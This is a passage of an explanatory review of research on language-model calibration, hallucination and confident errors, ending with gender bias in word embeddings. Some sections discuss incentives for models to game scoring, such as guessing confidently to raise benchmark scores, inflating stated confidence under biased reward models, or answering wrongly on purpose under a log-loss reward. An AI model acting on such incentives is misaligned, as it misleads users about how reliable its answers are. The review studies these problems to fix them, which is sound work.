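Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because the model only has to produce a letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that pretrained models were well calibrated on these questions and that post-training made this calibration worse.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to written answers. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning, mostly using a second language model. The most common answer counted as the model's answer, and its share of the responses as the model's confidence, so 35 responses of "Paris" would mean 70% confidence. In more than 650 tests on maths and trivia questions, pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always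 well calibrated, even the smallest ones.

Nobody trains models to match their confidence to their accuracy, but Nakkiran and colleagues have an explanation for how this could arise. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Making every wording of its most probable answer slightly less probable on those questions would reduce its training penalty. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty. The explanation also assumes, plausibly but without proof, that pretraining makes such easy improvements.

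To make the adjustment, the network must predict its answer before it writes the first word. That is easy for the capital of France but hard for a long calculation. As expected, pretrained models lost their calibration and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through maths problems, because the right answer was usually the most common one but many runs ended in wrong answers. If the most common answer is the one scored, a model that reached the right answer in 30 of 50 runs on every problem would have 60% confidence and 100% accuracy.

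Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the pretrained model and the instruction-tuned model were better calibrated than one also trained with direct preference optimisation. This may be because pretraining and instruction tuning both use a penalty that is lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate, while preference training does not. However, this comparison covers only one family of models.

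### Post-training and the chat format

Post-trained models usually run in a chat format, with hidden markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Either the training or the format could be to blame for the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two in six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They read confidence from the probabilities of the four options. These are the averages across the six models, with expected calibration error (ECE) as the measure of miscalibration:

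| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 68.1 | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8 | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9 | 0.22 |

Post-training therefore caused most of the problem. The effect varied widely between models, with an increase from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

The team then asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options separately. Even the pretrained models did badly, with an average ECE of 0.39, and the chat versions averaged 0.61. So a model can have accurate token probabilities and still state poor percentages. The test is harsh, because three of the four options are always wrong and a model that gives every option a high percentage scores very badly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated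 than their token probabilities.

In their main experiment, the researchers gave a model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as the user's suggestion. When the answer appeared as the model's own, its stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher. The difference was 27 points when the model rated its confidence from "very low" to "very high" and the ratings were converted to numbers. They suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right, which lowered ECE for all six models. This may not help anyone tell good answers from bad ones, though. Three-quarters of the options were wrong, so lowering confidence in every answer would tend to reduce ECE.

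### Is there a better signal inside the network?

A model might state inaccurate confidence percentages because the network has no information about its own reliability, or because that information does not affect what it writes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports evidence for the second explanation in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

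The researchers had each model attempt every question 50 times to find its success rate. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict that rate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe used only activations from before the model began its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, it explained up to 55% of the variation in success on new questions. A second probe, which predicted the confidence the model would state, explained up to 85% of the variation in that confidence.

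Each probe picks out a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, about what two unrelated directions would give. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend on something largely separate from the information about accuracy.

Miao and Ungar also used the first probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they shifted the activations until the stated confidence was close to the probe's prediction. On maths questions this reduced ECE from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral 7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Their conclusion that the problem is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit" goes too far, because nearly half of the variation in success remained unexplained. The probe also learned from a record of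 the model's successes and failures, so it may partly just detect the kinds of question the model gets wrong.

The researchers also found that when one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy in the model's activations became opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything. If reasoning is the cause, the instruction to solve the problem must be enough on its own to trigger the interference.

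*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of the network that raise a model's stated confidence. Two small chat models, with about 3 billion parameters each, answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, kept the rest of the prompt the same and measured the confidence again. In some cases the model's confidence fell sharply, which means it had been more confident in its wrong answer than it was in the correct one.

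Zhao and colleagues compared activations in those cases and traced the inflated confidence to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Mostly the same components mattered on all three sets of questions. The networks have more than 500,000 possible connections between components, and cutting the 3,000 most important removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones.

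Replacing the activations of ten components with average values reduced the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.018. A gentler adjustment had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). Some of the reduction in ECE may have come from giving most answers a similar low confidence, as with the Vision Transformer that had a very low ECE because its confidence was constant.

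### Do models hedge when they are guessing?

Most people never ask an assistant how confident it is as a percentage, so the only warning they could get is in its ordinary wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether that wording changes when a model has to guess. They wrote a complete and an incomplete version of each of 142 factual questions. One complete question asks which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete version asks "Of which tribe was this chief?" Both versions have the same expected answer, so a difference in errors comes from the missing detail and not from harder subject matter.

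Five open models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super) answered both versions of every question:

| Outcome (% of prompts) | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9 | 31.8 |
| Wrong | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7 | 33.7 |

The five models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer in only about a third of the incomplete cases, with rates from 31.7% to 35.9%. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. One would expect this if the usual tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

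Some of these wrong answers were true of a different person. For example, "Lakota" would be a correct answer to the question about the unnamed chief if he were Sitting Bull, but it doesn't match the answer key. It would mislead a user who had Geronimo in mind unless the model made its assumption clear. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated their assumption or noted that something was missing.

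Models used no hedge, such as "I think" or "might", in 75.3% of their wrong answers. They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference was too small to be much use. Sadi and colleagues measured how well hedging distinguishes wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

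Based on the hedging rates, we would expect only the wrong answer to be hedged in about 22% of pairs, and only the right one in about 8%. The other 70% would be ties, each counted as half, so the score would be roughly 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. The measured score was 0.56 on the study's full scale, which also has a level for emphatic wording such as "definitely".

Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to questions missing a key detail and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers therefore get little warning that the model had to guess what the question was about.

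The design has some weaknesses. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged both hedges and questions. They did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, so some of the "unhedged" answers contained a mild warning. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. When those questions were excluded, the error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8% when the detail was missing. The study covered only English and included no proprietary models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

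The 33.7% figure depends on a correction made after scoring. Although the two researchers who labelled the answers agreed closely, both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, against their own rules. An AI-assisted audit reviewed 468 replies and relabelled 247, including 238 replies to incomplete questions. The 33.7% represents 239 replies, and all but one got their label from the audit. The exception hit the length limit without producing any text. The correction is reasonable, since "could you provide more context?" is not a wrong answer, and the team published both sets of labels.

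### Rewarding accurate confidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however sure it sounds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for badly chosen confidence. The model writes an answer and then a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer.

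If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

One scoring rule gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and that 1 or 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average score is *p*² − (*p* − *q*)². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 95% earns about 0.24. Because of the *p*² term, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

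The log loss would not work in place of the Brier score, because a model could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right would score at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. On similar questions, ECE was 0.03 with their method and 0.37 after ordinary training, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.21, against 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 for the pretrained model. The improvement therefore carries over to new subjects, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

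In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same reward, written differently. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its accuracy rose slightly. In a separate comparison, 69% of wrong answers still had a stated confidence above 50% after temperature scaling, compared with 3% after the new training.

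Wang, Luo and colleagues found much less encouraging results in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues and compared its performance on two sets of maths problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

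Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to how the model stated its confidence before training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the responses it produces, so one that almost never states 30% confidence is almost never rewarded for doing so. The team proves that how often a model already states a value limits how strongly training can push it towards or away from that value.

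Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale. With the same reinforcement learning afterwards, this reduced ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on maths problems and from 31.2% to 18.2% on other subjects. They also report that the reward alone did not improve AUROC during training, but their main results on maths show that it rose from 0.72 for the original model to 0.82 after training with that reward. So even without the extra fine-tuning, the trained model was better than the original at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

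The April and September results conflict less than they seem to. The 0.049 pools several sets of questions, which can hide errors in opposite directions. Guo, Gu and colleagues also report results for each set, from which the trained model's average confidence can be worked out:

| Question set | Accuracy (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 14 | 23 | 0.089 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28 | 44 | 0.164 |
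| HotpotQA | 36 | 38 | 0.085 |
| Natural Questions | 48 | 50 | 0.033 |
| TriviaQA | 68 | 48 | 0.211 |

The model was overconfident on 2WikiMultihopQA and underconfident on TriviaQA, where training had barely reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.242. Its stated confidence followed difficulty better than in the September study, but it rose by only about 24 points between the hardest set and the easiest, while accuracy rose by 54.

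The remaining difference could come from the models, the subjects or the range of confidence each model used before training. To find out which, researchers would need to train both models with the same reward on the same questions, with and without the fine-tuning that widens the range. They would then compare confidence with accuracy separately on easy and hard questions.

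## Why does training produce confident errors?

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of training. Pretraining produces a model that makes up answers to questions like this, and later training gives it little reason to write "I don't know" instead. They first made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, then published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

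### Generating true statements and recognising them

Generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors, because any language model can also be used as a test of validity. The test accepts a statement if the model's probability of generating it is above a cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this test makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

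Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but false ones, with |*V*| and |*E*| for the number in each. "I don't know" counts as valid. The cutoff is 1/|*E*|. Half the test consists of valid statements, in proportion to how often they occur in text, and the other half consists of false statements picked at random. The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

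The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test the model gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the cutoff occur in the model's output with how often they occur in the kind of text it learned from.

Suppose Mr Hale's birthday is missing from the training data and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates the same probability, 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test cases, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No answer's probability is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the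 time, just above that minimum.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes the test can make:

- **It accepts a false statement.** Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|*E*|. The statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- **It rejects a valid statement.** If δ is small, the model generates statements below the cutoff about as often as they occur in real text. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be false.

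A model that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error. This is consistent with the theorem because, if the training text nearly always gave a date, the model's δ would be close to 1. But pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the training penalty.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will have to guess at a birthday it has never seen. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions in a sample are for people who appear only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next mention will be for someone new. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of birthdays seen once indicates how many others are missing from the sample altogether, though the model may still get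 right the ones it saw once.

With at least 99% probability, the exact bound for birthdays is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples and *s* is the share of them that contain a fact seen only once. With *s* at 20% and δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, but a billion guarantee about 19%. The theorem also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely and that each answer tells the model nothing about the others. Many real facts are easier to guess than that.

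The bound is a minimum, and models also make errors it doesn't predict. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in training text, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear several times, on personal web pages and in reference lists, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. A poor internal representation can also cause errors, even when there is a clear pattern to learn. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

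### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

The result about facts seen once extends an earlier theorem. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that when a model generates text without a prompt, its hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts seen once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration. One example in the paper is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, about half of the similar statements a calibrated model generates will be false.

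"Calibration", which the title seems to make undesirable, here means that a model generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in natural text, not that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if the model generates each of a group of statements with probability 0.001, those statements should have an average frequency of 0.001 in that text.

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated even if its output isn't calibrated to its training text. Suppose an assistant answers "I don't know" whenever it lacks a birthday, and gives the others with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't match the obituaries it learned from, because they give dates rather than saying "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala's theorem therefore doesn't rule out such an assistant. They say their result does not make hallucination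 inevitable, because post-training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated to its training text.

They give GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training as an example of that drawback, but the result concerns multiple-choice questions and is not direct evidence for the theorem.

The theorem also uses an unusual definition of truth. The follow-up paper *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in this framework is anything the source of the training text contains. If that source were Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

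### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" whenever pretraining has left it with only a guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is still higher than the zero for "I don't know".

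In a review of ten popular benchmarks from leaderboards in mid-2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues gave both SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

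| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to answer, not from having less knowledge.

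Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a change that makes a model more cautious can seem to make it worse. Kalai and colleagues tested this by adding a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and gave no final answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it does not show how many hallucinations in today's assistants come from developers' responses to those scores.

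### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score for three levels of *p*:

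| Threshold *t* | Penalty | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model should answer if it has an 80% chance of being right but not if it has a 60% chance. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

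Many exams have penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The main change Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model the scoring rule. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to it, and the best strategy for one benchmark may be wrong for another. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for also does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry.

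They tested this on the same four models, using an equivalent rule that gives partial credit for declining. The models declined more often as the threshold rose. The two-answer safeguard now improved the score at every threshold, so a developer would have a reason to adopt it. But without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by never answering, so telling a model the penalty for an error is not enough to make it suitably cautious.

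Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so in ordinary use, a model that did well on these tests would still have to judge how much an error would matter. The scoring also doesn't account for useful hedges, such as "probably 1986, but check".

### Do benchmarks now penalise wrong answers?

Some do. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a whole benchmark around the same idea. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without searching the web, and the instructions say that no answer is better than a wrong one. The main score is

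index = 100 × (right − wrong)/all questions,

so it runs from −100 to 100. The penalty equals the reward, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

When the index launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both reached 39% with their strongest settings, but they gave more wrong answers. A program that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of the index, though it also shows how often the models answered when they should have declined.

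The benchmark's separate "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get right. GPT-5's rate was 81%, but it was wrong on only about half of all the questions. These figures are also a poor guide to everyday use, because the makers chose questions that were hard for leading models.

AA-Omniscience doesn't fully follow Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because its instructions call for caution without specifying how confident a model should be before answering. A model that answered only when it was 90% sure would be following the instructions reasonably, but it would lose points by declining questions it had a 70% chance of getting right.

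### Reward for stated confidence

Preference training may add to overconfidence in another way. In one common form, a reward model learns to score answers as people would, and reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to earn high scores. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models score answers higher for expressing confidence. They added a random confidence rating to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher rating above the other, even when the answer was bad.

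The effect on the trained chat models is less consistent. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In their results for direct answers, expected calibration error (ECE) rose on five of six question sets for Mistral 7B but fell on four of six for Llama 3 8B.

A further comparison gives stronger evidence that the reward model affects calibration. When some training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model's preference could affect the result, expected calibration error (ECE) rose after reinforcement learning on five of the six sets for both models. The researchers then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. With that reward model, reinforcement learning lowered ECE on all six sets for both models.

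A biased reward is therefore a likely cause of inflated confidence scores, at least in small models. The experiment used numerical confidence scores, so it doesn't establish that reward models also reward "definitely" more than "I think", or that reward bias explains why chat models so rarely hedge when they are wrong.

### Errors about a supplied document

The argument about missing birthdays does not explain the error about Mr Hale's hip operation, because the model had the whole note in its input and did not need to remember anything about him. Kalai and Vempala say there is no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, since a system could compare its output with the source and discard anything unsupported. That works only if the system can reliably recognise unsupported statements, and current detectors still miss many.

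The more general bound covers answers to prompts, including requests to summarise a document. It implies that a calibrated model will write unsupported summaries if it can't tell them from supported ones. But there is no equivalent of counting facts seen once that predicts how often this will happen. Training on reference summaries that contain facts missing from their articles explains unsupported summaries more directly.

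Giving a model documents or a search engine supplies many of the facts it lacks, but doesn't change the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system can decline to answer. For example, a program could answer questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would be far less useful than ChatGPT, but it would not hallucinate if its database was correct.

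Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove that every language model must answer at least one question wrongly. They put all possible models in one numbered list and all possible questions in another. They define the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on the question that shares its number.

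The proof validly shows that no model on the list can match every possible set of truths. But the "truth" in the proof depends on the models' answers, so it need not resemble any real subject, and the proof gives no error rate for ordinary questions. Under its definition, a model also hallucinates when it answers "I don't know", because that answer doesn't match the truth.

Mohsin and colleagues base their second proof on a real problem, deciding whether a program will eventually stop. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. They conclude that a language model must hallucinate on infinitely many such questions, but they allow it to answer only "yes" or "no". A system could instead run each program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stopped and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never give a wrong answer, though it would leave infinitely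 many questions unanswered.

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, describe a similar 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues. They write that if it is correct, the practical aim should be to manage and disclose hallucinations rather than eliminate them. That may be sensible advice for current assistants, but these proofs give it little support, because they show only that no model can answer everything correctly. The difficulty in practice is knowing when to decline. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini left 63% of the questions unanswered and still got more of the rest wrong than right.

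## How did gender stereotypes get into word associations?

A model that always declined when it should could still write differently about Mr and Mrs Hale. Rickman found such differences in language models' summaries. Researchers had already found gender stereotypes in word embeddings, a much simpler technology. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Other programs, such as those that rank web pages or read CVs, can use these vectors as a rough dictionary of word meanings. Because an embedding doesn't write text, it is easier to trace where its associations come from.

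### Learning words from their neighbours

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two ways to learn vectors from ordinary text, which became known as word2vec. In one, a simple network guesses a missing word from the four words before it and the four after. In the other, called skip-gram, the network starts from a word and predicts its neighbours. Each word has one vector, *v*, for its role as the starting word and another, *u*, for its role as a neighbour. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives the probability of a neighbour as

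P(neighbour | word) = e^(*u*·*v*) ÷ Σ e^(*u*′·*v*),

where *u*·*v* means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Classifiers turn logits into probabilities in the same way. Training adjusts the vectors to make the real neighbours more probable.

Two words that appear near similar words therefore get similar vectors, even if they never appear together. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "ward" and "patient". If "nurse" also appears near "she" more often than "doctor" does, the vectors will reflect that difference, because training treats a pronoun like any other neighbouring word. Researchers usually measure how similar two words are by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which equals the dot product *u*·*v* when every vector has length 1.

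Differences between vectors also carry meaning. If a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman", the closest word is "queen". In the same way, "biggest" minus "big" plus "small" gives "smallest". The search excludes the three input words, so it can't return any of them, even if one is the closest match.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why this arithmetic works in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. In their theory, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and each attribute separately multiplies the word's chances of appearing near any other word. If the female attribute makes a word three times as likely to appear near "dress", then "queen" is three times as likely as "king" to appear there, and "woman" three times as likely as "man". On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by three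 means adding a fixed amount, so the step from "king" to "queen" is the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

The theory agrees well with word counts from Wikipedia. It also explains an earlier finding that such analogies survive when researchers delete every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart. Information about gender is spread across the co-occurrences of many other words, so the representation of a word such as "nurse" can include part of the difference between "man" and "woman" even though the word is not female by definition.

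### Occupations between "she" and "he"

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a public word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. They write that one might have hoped for little gender bias in it because professional journalists wrote many of the articles. The embedding represents each of 3 million words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. The researchers kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1.

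The researchers subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction, then measured how far each occupation lay along it. Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were nearest the "she" end, and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher were nearest the "he" end. Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The embedding's ranking correlated moderately with their judgments (0.51). It correlated more strongly (0.81) with the ranking from a second embedding, which was trained on web pages using a different method, GloVe, so the pattern is not limited to Google News or word2vec.

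Counting phrases would have given a misleading answer. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender mainly when they find it unusual. The embedding still places "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male", because it is based on all the words that appear near a given word.

The researchers also had a program generate analogies. It looked for pairs of words, *x* and *y*, that differ in the same way as "she" and "he", using the score

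cos(she − he, *x* − *y*).

Word pairs more than a distance of 1 apart scored zero, which kept the two words related in meaning. Ten workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. At least five of the ten rated the pair as gender-appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen–king, and as stereotyped in 29, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry.

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe how such associations could do harm. In their example, someone searches for a computer science student at a university where the students' web pages are nearly identical except for the names. A search engine using an embedding that places computing terms closer to male names could rank John's page above Mary's.

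### Bias between two neutral words

The link between "nurse" and "she" is direct bias, because it connects a neutral word with a gendered one. Indirect bias connects two neutral words through gender. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", though receptionists have no more to do with one sport than the other. This is probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations.

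To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, the researchers removed the gender part of both vectors, rescaled them to length 1 and measured the similarity again:

gender share = (original similarity − similarity without gender) ÷ original similarity.

Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". For "pitcher" and "softball" the share was −1%, as expected, since a pitcher is a player in the game. Two words can also lean toward the same gender and be similar for good reasons. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be related anyway.

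### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a correction in three steps:

1. **Find the gender direction.** They took ten pairs, such as she–he, mother–father and Mary–John, subtracted one word from the other in each pair, and found the single direction that best accounted for all ten differences.
2. **Neutralise.** For every word that should be neutral, they removed the part of its vector that lay along this direction and scaled the rest back to length 1.
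3. **Equalise.** They adjusted pairs such as grandmother–grandfather so that the two words differed only in gender.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the first number represents gender and the second everything else, with "she" at (0.8, 0.6), "he" at (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8). The similarity of "nurse" to "she" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its similarity to "he" is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Neutralising "nurse" sets its gender number to 0, giving (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. Its similarity to each pronoun is now 0.6.

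Equalising would not change "she" and "he" in this example because they are already mirror images. But suppose "grandmother" is at (0.6, 0.8), "grandfather" at (−0.8, 0.6) and a neutralised "babysit" at (0, 1). "Babysit" is still more similar to "grandmother" (0.8) than to "grandfather" (0.6). Equalising gives both grandparent words the average second number, 0.7, and sets their first numbers to about 0.71 and −0.71 to keep their lengths at 1. "Babysit" then has a similarity of 0.7 to each.

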